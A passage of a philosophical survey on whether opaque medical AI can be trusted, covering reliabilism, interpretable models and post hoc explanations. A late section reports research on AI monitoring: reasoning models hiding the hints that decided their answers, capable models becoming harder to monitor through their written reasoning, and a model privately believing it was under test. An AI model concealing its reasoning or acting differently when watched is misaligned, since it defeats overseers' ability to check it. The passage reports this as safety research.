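Durán now sorts the indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, the handling of data and behaviour on unfamiliar cases. For example, developers of a program that predicts how a disease will progress can check its predictions against the records of earlier patients with the same form of the disease. Technical indicators can also count against a system. Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses after its makers failed to test the software thoroughly. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to prevent harm when the software failed.

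The second type, scientific practice, concerns whether developers worked with experts in the field to build established knowledge into a system. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, which researchers used to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. It combined research papers and drug data into a graph of relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. The graph showed, among other things, that baricitinib acts on a protein linked to the virus's entry into cells. Durán imagines another version that finds a drug purely from patterns in data. He calls such systems "just a bunch of data analysis" and thinks researchers should not believe their outputs until they have related those outputs to other knowledge and run clinical trials. Many networks that read medical images seem to fit this description, since they learn from labelled scans without any theory of the disease.

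Social scrutiny is the third type. After the baricitinib announcement, other researchers warned that the drug also weakens a natural defence against viruses and could harm patients with weak immune systems. The team behind the finding largely agreed, and further laboratory tests supported the team's belief in the drug. Through debates like this, a community settles how much evidence it requires and which errors it will tolerate.

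According to Durán, no single indicator can guarantee reliability, and the importance of each depends on the setting. He leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict. His main example also gives his case only limited support. He mentions the graph as one way of making BenevolentAI transparent, so a defender of transparency could endorse the same belief for a different reason. The debate about baricitinib also concerned a drug whose effects researchers could study without the program. It shows how a community can check an output, but not how it would assess an opaque system whose outputs it had no other way to check.

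### A network that sorted faces into criminal and non-criminal

In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of ranking, which means that, given one photograph from each group, it rated the convicted or wanted person as more likely to be criminal about 95% of the time. Durán mistakenly takes the score to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly.

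Wu and Zhang then retrained the network on randomly assigned labels to check that it had not merely memorised the photographs. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. They also tried to allow for differences in lighting, angle and clothing. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

Durán regards the network as unreliable despite these results. He argues that developers can manufacture high accuracy by selecting data and adjusting settings, and that a model can predict well while being badly wrong about the world, as Ptolemy's model of the planets was. Above all, the categories "criminal" and "non-criminal" had no connection to any established research on crime. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, which the network did not take into account. The network therefore had some technical indicators in its favour but none of the second type.

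A reliabilist can accept much of this verdict without looking beyond reliability. The check with random labels shows that the two sets of photographs differed in some consistent way, but the difference might come from how they were collected. If research on crime gives no reason to expect a link between face shape and convictions, the network will probably fail on photographs from other sources. Here, knowledge about crime serves only as evidence of how often the network would be wrong.

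But Durán also says that Wu and Zhang could not justifiably believe that someone was a criminal from facial traits alone, no matter how accurate their network was. Suppose its outputs matched conviction records 95% of the time in tests across fifty countries. It would then be a reliable predictor of convictions, if reliability means giving mostly true outputs. Durán could reply that a conviction record is a poor measure of criminality. A reliabilist could agree, because the outputs would then be right about convictions but often wrong about criminality, which is what people took them to predict. But a strict reliabilist could not reject the predictions of convictions merely because no theory supported them.

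Durán can reject them, because his definition allows "scientifically valid" in place of "true". But a belief's justification then depends partly on whether good scientific reasons support it, which reliability was supposed to explain. Conee and Feldman describe an extreme case of this, a theory that recognises only two processes, believing on adequate evidence and believing on inadequate evidence, and they observe that it is reliabilist in name only.

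So the verdict on Wu and Zhang does depend on reasons about content. But these reasons concern the task, and people can assess them without knowing how the network works. Before anyone trained a network, a police force could have asked what faces have to do with crime. Learning that the network relied on, say, the curve of the mouth would have strengthened the objection, and Durán acknowledges in a footnote that defenders of post hoc explanations could make this point.

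### Rare but serious errors

Under computational reliabilism, a reliable system will still sometimes be wrong. In 2020 Humphreys objected that even a rare error can be serious enough to stop us calling a system reliable, and named such errors statistically insignificant but serious errors. Durán illustrates the objection with a face recognition program that nearly always identifies the right suspect but one day picks out an innocent person, a mistake that hardly changes its success rate.

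An error can be serious because of the harm it does, as a false accusation is. That harm is a good reason to require other evidence before arresting anyone, but it doesn't make the program's next identification less likely to be correct. An error can also be serious because it is bizarre. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman 2023) describes image classifiers that mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough and a dragonfly on a yellow shovel for a banana. Humphreys suggested that bad enough errors undermine the belief that whoever makes them knows what they are talking about, as they would for a doctor who mistook a foot for a lung. The inference is weaker for a network, since networks that make such mistakes can be very good at classifying ordinary photographs. But the mistakes suggest that the network relies on different features than people do, in which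 case its success on ordinary photographs is little evidence that it will succeed on unusual ones.

In his reply, Durán first separates random errors from systematic ones. He regards a random error, a one-off malfunction that nobody can reproduce, as bad luck that leaves the system's reliability intact. To tell the two apart, he proposes running the program again under similar conditions. If the same grave error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic. This test is of little use for most medical networks, because a locked model will repeat almost any mistake when run again, whether it is the only mistake in a million cases or one of thousands.

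For systematic errors, Durán recommends finding the reliability indicator that failed. He distinguishes three kinds of failure.

| Problem with the indicator | Example | Durán's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It holds only under certain conditions | A face recognition program designed for uncovered faces meets people in surgical masks | Suspend trust under the new conditions until someone adapts the program |
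| It is the wrong indicator | Wu and Zhang offer high accuracy as proof that their network detects criminals | Replace it with a better one, such as agreement with theories of crime |
| It is missing | NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flags a woman because her pets' prescriptions are in her name | Have doctors and researchers scrutinise the output, and let their judgement override the earlier assessment |

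These are sensible ways to respond to a known error, but they do little to protect people who relied on the program before anyone noticed it. Surgical masks are easy to spot, but a hospital may not realise that a new scanner produces slightly different images. Durán also replies that algorithms will always make some mistakes, and that Humphreys may be expecting more than any theory of knowledge can provide. He notes that BenevolentAI's discovery remained valuable even though baricitinib endangered some patients. That is fair, but doctors knew which patients were at risk and could avoid giving them the drug. An opaque system's rare errors may have nothing in common that doctors can recognise.

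### Which cases reliability covers

Durán defines reliability over "an appropriate range of cases" but gives no general rule for choosing the range. Reliabilists have long faced a closely related difficulty, the generality problem. In Conee and Feldman's example, a woman looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. She has formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She has also recognised a maple from its distinctive appearance, which is very reliable, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a pane of glass), which is usually very unreliable. All three descriptions are true of the same event, and reliabilism doesn't settle whether her belief is justified until somebody specifies which description matters.

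Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle, since otherwise we could pick whichever description gives the answer we already favour. It must give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified. It must also not rely on judgements about evidence that have nothing to do with reliability. They examined solutions based on common sense, science and context, and concluded that the prospects were "worse than bleak".

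The same problem arises whenever someone quotes a single figure for an AI system. Buijsman cites a study in which programs that classified faces by gender were about 99% accurate for white men but as low as 65.3% accurate for the group they served worst. If 80% of the faces in a test belonged to white men and the rest to people in the worst-served group, overall accuracy would be about 92%. A belief about a woman in that group would then come from a program that is 92% reliable for everyone in the test but 65% reliable for people like her.

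Buijsman argues that we cannot measure reliability over every possible input, because almost no network would then be reliable. When researchers showed a classifier vehicles in all sorts of positions, it misclassified 97% of the poses, though it had been perfect on the usual ones. But the range of inputs cannot be too narrow either. Someone who adds numbers instead of multiplying them will get 2 × 2 right, so their method would count as perfectly reliable if that were the only case considered. Buijsman also rejects defining the range by the training data, which may leave out ordinary cases, or by the developers' intentions, since developers can be too ambitious or fail to foresee what their system can do.

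He proposes to limit the range in two ways. If a program labels a picture "hammer", the relevant cases are those in which it gives that label and those in which it should, so both false alarms and misses count. Among these cases, we should look at inputs that differ from the actual one only in small and plausible ways. He adds that success across this range must not be accidental, which it would not be if, for example, the program had learned from many similar cases.

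This gives sensible results for the gender classifiers, and it matches what a patient would want to know, which is how well a system works for people like her. But it is hard to decide which inputs are alike. Buijsman notes that altering a single pixel can change a network's output dramatically, so two scans that look identical to a radiologist may differ in whatever the network has learned to use. To choose the range well, people need some idea of what the network responds to. They can learn some of this from outside by varying the inputs, but this is still partly knowledge of how the network works.

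Even a well-chosen range may hold only for one place or period. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally, citing Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. The program was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best judgement. Buijsman cites programs that accurately forecast demand for products until the pandemic changed what people bought. Computational reliabilism can accommodate both cases, but a doctor deciding whether to trust a system needs to know in advance where it stops being reliable.

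### What people can learn from outside

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) raises three further problems for the theory. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) responds briefly to each.

One problem is how the indicators justify trusting an output, and which properties of a system should count towards its reliability. An excellent team, for example, can still build a poor program. Durán compares his indicators with the things that make a microscope trustworthy, such as the laws of optics, a skilled observer and a scientific community able to judge the observer's reports, but he declines to discuss how the indicators work. It would help to separate what makes a system reliable, such as good training data, from what only indicates that it is reliable, such as a good result in external validation.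 Ferrario and colleagues reply that users can rely on a broad set of indicators, set out in a checklist and open to challenge. This is convincing as long as the indicators are independent of one another. Expert endorsement, for instance, adds little if the experts are relying on the same test results as everyone else.

Alvarado also argues that an artefact's internal features are essential to its reliability. The microscope seems to support this, since we trust it partly because optics explains how its lenses form an image. Ferrario and colleagues accept that knowing a system's internal properties can help show that it is reliable, but they consider this knowledge often optional. Durán and Jongsma conceded more in 2021, when they called transparency necessary, though not sufficient, to establish that an opaque algorithm is reliable. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational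 reliabilism does not require transparency.

Opacity also hides the causes of errors. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who says that when deep learning fails, users cannot tell whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a change in the environment. This is a problem for Durán's own treatment of systematic errors, which requires people to trace each error to the indicator that failed. With NarxCare, they could look up the prescriptions and find that some were for pets. When a system misreads a scan, there may be no comparable records to check. Ferrario and colleagues recommend monitoring, procedures for escalating problems and control over updates. These measures should help staff notice failures, but staff may still be unable to diagnose them. The team that rejected the pneumonia network knew about one flaw and worried about others it could not find.

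Evidence from outside an algorithm can sometimes be enough to show that it is reliable. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. Its data are so sparse that many very different images would fit them, and astronomers cannot observe a black hole up close to see which is right. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that astronomers can still establish the reliability of opaque learned algorithms, provided that other methods supply independent checks on the results. They see little need for interpretable methods where such checks exist.

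They are more cautious about the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The simulations of the hot gas around it are themselves opaque, which limits what a learned model could add. The same condition can be applied to medicine. A biopsy is an independent check on a suspicious scan, but doctors may have nothing comparable for a treatment recommendation that combines thousands of facts in a way nobody has tried before.

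### Judging the human and the system together

Schmidt and Blatt object that computational reliabilism locates reliability in the wrong process. A program's output becomes a belief only when someone reads and interprets it, so the process that needs to be reliable includes that person. They imagine a rescue robot whose screen displays "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that a door is certainly there, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another.

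Ferrario and colleagues develop a similar idea into a definition. A third party, such as a patient, is justified in accepting a prediction that a human and an AI system have made together if and only if a reliable interaction between the two produced it. One indicator of such reliability is complementarity, which means that the pair makes fewer errors than either would alone. In symbols, the gain is

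min(L_H, L_AI) − L_HAI,

where L_H, L_AI and L_HAI are the errors of the human, the system and the pair on the same cases. Suppose that, on 1,000 scans, a radiologist would make 80 errors, a program 60 and the two together 50. The gain is 10 errors avoided, compared with using the program alone.

To decide whether this gain is worthwhile, Ferrario and colleagues subtract the cost multiplied by λ, the improvement an institution requires for each unit of cost. If working together took 40 extra hours and the hospital required at least one avoided error for every five hours, it would need to avoid 8 errors, so a gain of 10 would be enough. A hospital with fewer radiologists might require one for every two hours, or 20 errors, and the collaboration would not be worthwhile there.

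Complementarity doesn't prove that a pair is reliable, since two very poor judges can do better together than either does alone and still be wrong most of the time. A pair can also be reliable without it, because nobody could improve on a perfect program. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want hospitals to consider it along with the other indicators, including staff training and accuracy for different groups of patients. They also acknowledge that pairs often do no better than their better member alone.

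The proposal makes an important improvement on Durán's definition by counting the user's checking as part of the process. Ferrario and colleagues describe a student who uses an error-prone chatbot for his mathematics exercises, testing its steps and checking them against his textbook. Durán's definition implies that he is not justified in believing any of its answers, because the chatbot is unreliable. That is clearly wrong if he has checked an answer carefully, and the proposal allows his belief in that answer to be justified.

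However, the generality problem returns in a new form. Ferrario and colleagues measure the reliability of a way of working that different qualified people may follow, but a patient sees one particular doctor. The hospital's overall results may be weak evidence of how reliable a doctor is who has just started using the program, and most doctors will not have handled enough cases with it to have their reliability measured separately.

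### From belief to action

Someone can be justified in acting on an output without being justified in believing it. Durán and Jongsma consider justified belief necessary for acting, though they deny that it is enough. If the rescue robot's radiation sensor is unreliable and its alarm sounds, the operator may not be justified in believing that there is radiation in the room. She should probably still keep her colleagues out until someone has checked, because exposure could be very harmful and waiting would do little harm.

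Schmidt and Blatt argue that the rate of true beliefs a process needs to count as reliable depends on the moral stakes, so performance that is adequate for sorting holiday photographs may be inadequate for finding bombs. Alternatively, we could say that the operator has the same evidence in both cases but needs more before acting when lives are at risk. This keeps belief and action separate, as Durán and Jongsma want to, and has the advantage that a system does not become less reliable just because someone uses it for a more dangerous job.

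Schmidt and Blatt also argue that a theory meant to guide action cannot depend on reliability that nobody knows about. Most users cannot assess a system themselves, so they need institutions to test and certify it. A doctor who follows a certified system can then give a reason for trusting it, although the reason is about the system and would be the same for every patient.

Dose-AI shows how hard it is to limit the theory to belief. Durán and Jongsma say that staff are justified in trusting that its dose is right. But its recommendation may contain a judgement about how much suffering a longer life is worth, as Véliz and colleagues warned. If the program only predicted the effects of each dose, its record could justify believing those predictions, and the doctor and patient would still have to choose a dose. If it recommends a single dose and they believe that dose is right, they have almost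 nothing left to decide.

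## The case for interpretable models and for explanations after the fact

If dose-AI were a formula short enough to read, a doctor could find the weight it gave to side effects and change it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions call for such models, and that hospitals and courts usually lose no accuracy by using them. Others would keep the opaque system and attach an explanation to it. Both camps deny that accuracy is enough, but Rudin thinks that explanations added afterwards often mislead the people who rely on them.

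### Whether readable models are less accurate

London's charge of lethal prejudice assumes that a hospital has to give up accuracy to get a model its staff can follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary in every case. Her main claim is about structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age, blood pressure or number of arrests. When such data is well prepared, she writes, neural networks often do no better than much simpler methods. DARPA, the US defence research agency, illustrated the supposed trade-off with a chart in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart wasn't based on any data and that its axes had no units.

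Her own experience came from helping to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair tickets, manhole inspections and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved accuracy much more by reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the records were created, and then reprocessing the data. The most accurate models they ended up with were short and had meaningful inputs.

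Rudin's example from criminal justice is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its maker keeps the formula secret. A model with three if-then rules that use only a person's age and number of past crimes is equally accurate. This mainly shows that secrecy does not make the program more accurate, since a secret formula need not be complicated. But Rudin also cites studies in which interpretable models predicted rearrest for many types of crime about as well as standard machine learning methods did.

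The shorter model has practical advantages too. If clerks independently mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 2% of forms with two entries. Judges can also see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges are supposed to consider it separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

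### Images and text

The evidence is weaker for images. Rudin accepts that deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, brought major gains there, and claims only that developers can build some forms of interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports that Rudin and Joanna Radin found several studies that had done this. But making some parts of a network readable does not let a person follow its whole calculation. AsymMirai, for example, is still partly a neural network, yet it ranked women's risks somewhat less well than Mirai did.

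In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) agree with Rudin about predictions based on relatively few items from a patient's records. But they expect interpretable models to be meaningfully less accurate for images and genetic sequences, where each case consists of a huge number of individually meaningless values. Text is probably harder still. Rudin favours short models partly because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, but the largest language models have trillions of weights.

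Rudin says she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, though she allows that there may be some. According to Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, she would permit a black box only if somebody had shown that no interpretable model could match it. No developer could literally meet this condition, because failing to find such a model doesn't prove that none exists. A weaker rule would be workable if it required developers to make a serious attempt to build an interpretable model and publish how it compared with the black box. Even London could accept that rule.

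### What doctors do with a system they cannot follow

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard go further than Rudin and argue that a less accurate system may sometimes be better for patients. A diagnostic system helps only if doctors use its outputs well, and experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even small mistakes. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. It is more common when users regard the algorithm as opaque, and it can persist even when following the advice would give better results.

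An invented example shows how this could outweigh a difference in accuracy. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80 cases out of 100. An opaque system is right in 90, but the doctors follow it only half the time, regardless of whether it is right, so they are right in 85. A readable system is right in 88, and they follow it four times out of five, so they are right in about 86, and the less accurate system does slightly more good. If the doctors followed the opaque system just as often, however, they would be right in 88.

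The argument therefore depends on how doctors behave, which can change. Babic and colleagues cite growing evidence that people are more willing to accept an algorithm's predictions if they can interact with it, for example by changing the inputs and seeing what happens. This doesn't require anyone to understand how the algorithm works internally. But it isn't always good for doctors to follow a system more readily, since they may also follow its mistakes.

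Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also note that accuracy isn't always what clinicians want most. In one study, some pathologists wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, but others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas for them to judge. For the second group, a system that shows why it chose an area may be more useful than one that is slightly more accurate.

All of this is consistent with London's demand for trials that measure patients' health, because such trials would include the effects of aversion. But it is a reason against choosing the more accurate system before anyone has run such a trial. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard say that a blanket preference for accuracy may be a lethal prejudice, which seems right if "accuracy" means the system's score on past cases.

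### How a post hoc explanation works

Where an interpretable model would be less accurate, post hoc explanations seem to offer an alternative. One of the best known methods is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the opaque system on each without looking inside it, and fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.

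Suppose an opaque system estimates that a patient with low oxygen and confusion has a 75% risk of dying. To explain this estimate, LIME runs the system on versions of the patient without one or both signs. The table gives each version's weight, the system's output, and the output of the best-fitting simple formula. All the figures are invented.

| Version of the patient | Weight | System's risk | Formula's risk |
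|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen and confusion | 1 | 75% | 70% |
| Low oxygen only | 1/2 | 30% | 40% |
| Confusion only | 1/2 | 10% | 20% |
| Neither | 1/4 | 10% | −10% |

The formula is

risk = −10 + 50 × (low oxygen) + 30 × (confusion),

where each sign counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The doctor would see only the two contributions, 50 points for low oxygen and 30 for confusion. Real uses of LIME involve more features and hundreds or thousands of altered copies. For an image, the method hides patches of the picture instead of removing signs.

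The explanation correctly shows the doctor that both signs matter for this patient and that low oxygen matters more. But it does not show how the system combines them. Confusion changes the system's output only when oxygen is also low, whereas the formula always adds 30 points for it. For someone with neither sign, the formula gives a negative risk, which is impossible.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), another popular method, divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features. If the baseline is a patient with neither sign, there are 65 points to divide. Low oxygen adds 20 points if it is counted first and 65 if it is counted after confusion, so SHAP gives it the average, 42.5, and confusion gets the other 22.5. SHAP and LIME give different figures for the same patient and system, and neither shows that confusion alone has no effect.

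### The charge that explanations mislead

Rudin argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. Where the two differ, users don't know which to believe. She adds that if one explanation in ten is incorrect, people cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the model. But people who distrust the explanations may have other grounds for trusting the model, such as a trial. A doctor who trusts it on those grounds, however, has less need of the explanation.

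An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a program that used only those two could produce the same pattern. The formula described a trend in the scores, which may be an important fact about their effects, but it didn't show how COMPAS calculated them.

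Heat maps have a different weakness: they leave out too much. Rudin shows two maps of a network's response to a photograph of a dog. One is meant to explain why the picture might show a Siberian husky, the other why it might show a flute, and they look almost the same. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a similar criticism of medical heat maps in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A bright patch over part of a lung doesn't show what the network found there, so doctors tend to assume it found what they would have looked for themselves.

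Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the system better. They add that changing a few pixels of an image may produce a very different explanation, and even experts cannot say why. They would rather regulators relied on clinical trials, except for decisions about fairness, such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. For those, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate.

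Explanations are hard to evaluate because there is usually no correct explanation to compare them with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two tests. Each method should first be stable, meaning that it gives consistent explanations for closely related cases, and different methods should then agree with one another. They require stability first because several methods can agree and all be wrong. Passing both tests is not conclusive. In the example above, LIME and SHAP would both be stable, and they agree that confusion adds to the risk, but neither shows that it does so only when oxygen is low.

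### The defence of approximations

Joshua Hatherley, who had listed many of these weaknesses with Sparrow and Howard, now defends post hoc explanations. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue that these methods can be useful even though they only approximate the system. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false. An explanation may likewise give doctors functional understanding, meaning the ability to predict how a system's output would change if the input changed.

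The LIME example supports them up to a point. According to the formula, the system's estimate of the patient's risk would fall more if her oxygen returned to normal than if her confusion cleared, and the system's own outputs show the same. (Treating low oxygen might affect her real risk differently.) A doctor who learned this would know more about the system than one who saw only "75%". But she would go wrong if she applied the same formula to a confused patient with normal oxygen, so the explanation should come with a warning about where it applies.

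Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring also reply to the objection that an explanation of an output is not a reason to accept it. They agree, but think the explanation can help a doctor justify a decision when combined with information about who built the system, how well it performs and where it is known to fail. That justification would depend heavily on the system's record. The explanation could connect it to the particular patient, if the explanation is accurate for her.

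### A true report about a model

Even a perfect explanation of a model may reveal nothing about disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, represent the situation as a chain:

f ← h ← g

Here f is the real process that researchers want to understand, h is a model trained to imitate it, and g is an explanation of the model. The arrows point from each approximation to what it approximates. Researchers check reliability by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness by asking whether the explanation correctly describes what the model computes. Neither check examines how the real process works, so passing both doesn't show that the model works the same way.

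Their main example is a set of networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the images and on the markers that radiographers use to label left and right. The maps accurately reflected what the networks used, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. But the markers had nothing to do with the disease. They differed because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

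External validation exposed that error, but it would miss a false clue that was present at every hospital. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the X-ray table at every hospital where researchers test a network. A network that detects posture will then make the same predictions as one that detects disease, so no test on those patients can tell the two apart. Researchers would need images of sick patients lying as healthy patients do, which the data don't include. They would have to alter an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way, and both require some prior knowledge of the disease or of how hospitals take X-rays.

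Oh and Jin then imagine a model that is right about every possible case. It might still work quite differently from the process it predicts. For example, one program may add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both print 5,050, but an accurate description of one program doesn't explain how the other works.

This is a serious problem for scientists who use explanations to discover mechanisms. It matters less to a doctor who only wants a correct prediction, and Oh and Jin accept that reliability can be enough in that case. Their X-ray example even shows how explanations can help. The maps alone could not show that the markers were a false clue, but anyone who looked at the maps and knew what the markers were for could see it.

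The argument also applies to the interpretable models Rudin prefers. A short formula shows exactly how its output is calculated, but the readable pneumonia model still gave asthma a misleading weight, and doctors needed to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to explain why. Reading a model lets experts compare it with what they know, which helps little when they know little about the subject, as with lithium.

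### Whether explanations help people catch errors

If explanations are useful because they let experts apply their own knowledge, doctors who see them should catch more of a system's mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heat maps on the chest X-rays.

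| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 points |
| Standard predictions with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard one, and heat maps did little to prevent it. Results for biased predictions with and without maps differed by about two points, which could be due to chance. The clinicians worked from written cases, so they could not examine the patients or order tests, which might have revealed some of the errors.

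Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring describe a study by Senoner and colleagues that got a better result. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with an AI system and heat maps than with the system alone. They were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. The task may be one reason for the difference. A radiologist can look at a highlighted spot and see whether there is a lesion, but a highlighted patch is less useful for deciding which of three illnesses is causing a patient's breathing trouble.

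Other experiments, most of them outside medicine, have had similarly mixed results. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite one in which explanations helped people predict how a model would respond to changed inputs, and others in which explanations increased automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking. In another study, people reported similar trust in a system whether its explanations were genuine or empty, so users' trust is a poor measure of how good a system's explanations are.

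Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring suggest making people give their own answer before they see the system's, or making them wait thirty seconds. These measures might help, but they would also help with a system that gave no explanation. To show that explanations are worth having, an experiment needs to include cases in which the system is wrong and count how many of those errors people catch.

### Reasons that language models write

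Language models can generate explanations of their own outputs without a separate method, and many write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. If the model needs this text to work out the answer, the text may reveal much about the computation. But the model may also reach its answer in other ways and write reasoning that merely fits it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In most of these cases, someone reading the reasoning would have missed something that decided the answer.

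Incomplete reasoning can still be worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far better for detecting misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and answers. It is unclear whether this advantage will last. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studied two model abilities that make the text less revealing: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains.

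Wang and colleagues found that a model gets better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning as it gets better at predicting text in its initial training, and that some changes to a network's design improve this ability further. Later training, either by trial and reward or on text produced by other models, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. They call both abilities imperfect proxies, and neither shows that any particular chain of thought is false, but they still conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. This weakens the hope that progress will make AI more explainable, since the same improvement that makes models more capable also lets them do more without writing it down.

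### Reading the network itself

Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by examining activations, the numbers that a network's units produce as it runs. Anthropic's team long aimed to break networks down into understandable components and describe how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the previous year the team moved towards research that could help with safety within about six to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

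A newer technique, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains one model to describe a set of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must have carried. When the researchers applied the technique to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

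This check is stronger than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that the description is true. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithfulness, so the two models could in principle come to use words in ways a human reader would misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with independent methods. A hospital would need similar confirmation before relying on such a description to explain a diagnosis.

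Some researchers are more hopeful about the original goal. Many had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same unit, because a well-known image network had a unit that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this conclusion rested on flaws in early networks and on weak tools. He reports that ordinary improvements to that image network's design make at least 99% of the units in its last layer easy to interpret, and he believes researchers can now understand most units even in models with trillions of weights.

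Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, networks are much less mysterious than most people in this debate assume, but knowing what each unit responds to is still far from enough to explain how billions of them together produce one recommendation. Oh and Jin's argument implies that even a complete account of the computation would describe only the network. A doctor would still need medical knowledge or a trial to find out whether what the network had learned was true of her patients.

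## The objection that a good record is not a reason

Suppose researchers have run such a trial and the system did well. A doctor orders an operation because the system recommended it, and the patient asks why. If she can say only that the system is usually right, critics of reliabilism think she has not answered him. They rely on two related ideas. People are answerable for a decision if others may demand justifying reasons for it, and accountable if those others can also judge the answer and attach consequences to it. The objection then runs as follows:

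1. Anyone accountable for a decision about a person must be able to answer for it.
2. Answering for a decision means giving reasons that bear on that person's case.
3. "The system is usually right" bears on the system and not on the case.
4. So someone who can say only that the system is usually right has not answered for the decision.

This conclusion doesn't imply that the doctor was wrong to order the operation. A rule against acting on opaque systems would need a further premise, that nobody should make a decision they cannot answer for, however much good it would do. People who put accuracy first can reject that premise and accept the rest of the argument. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, describes their thought that, given a choice between a treatment doctors can explain and one that works better for unknown reasons, you would want the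 one that works better.

### Reasons of the doctor's own

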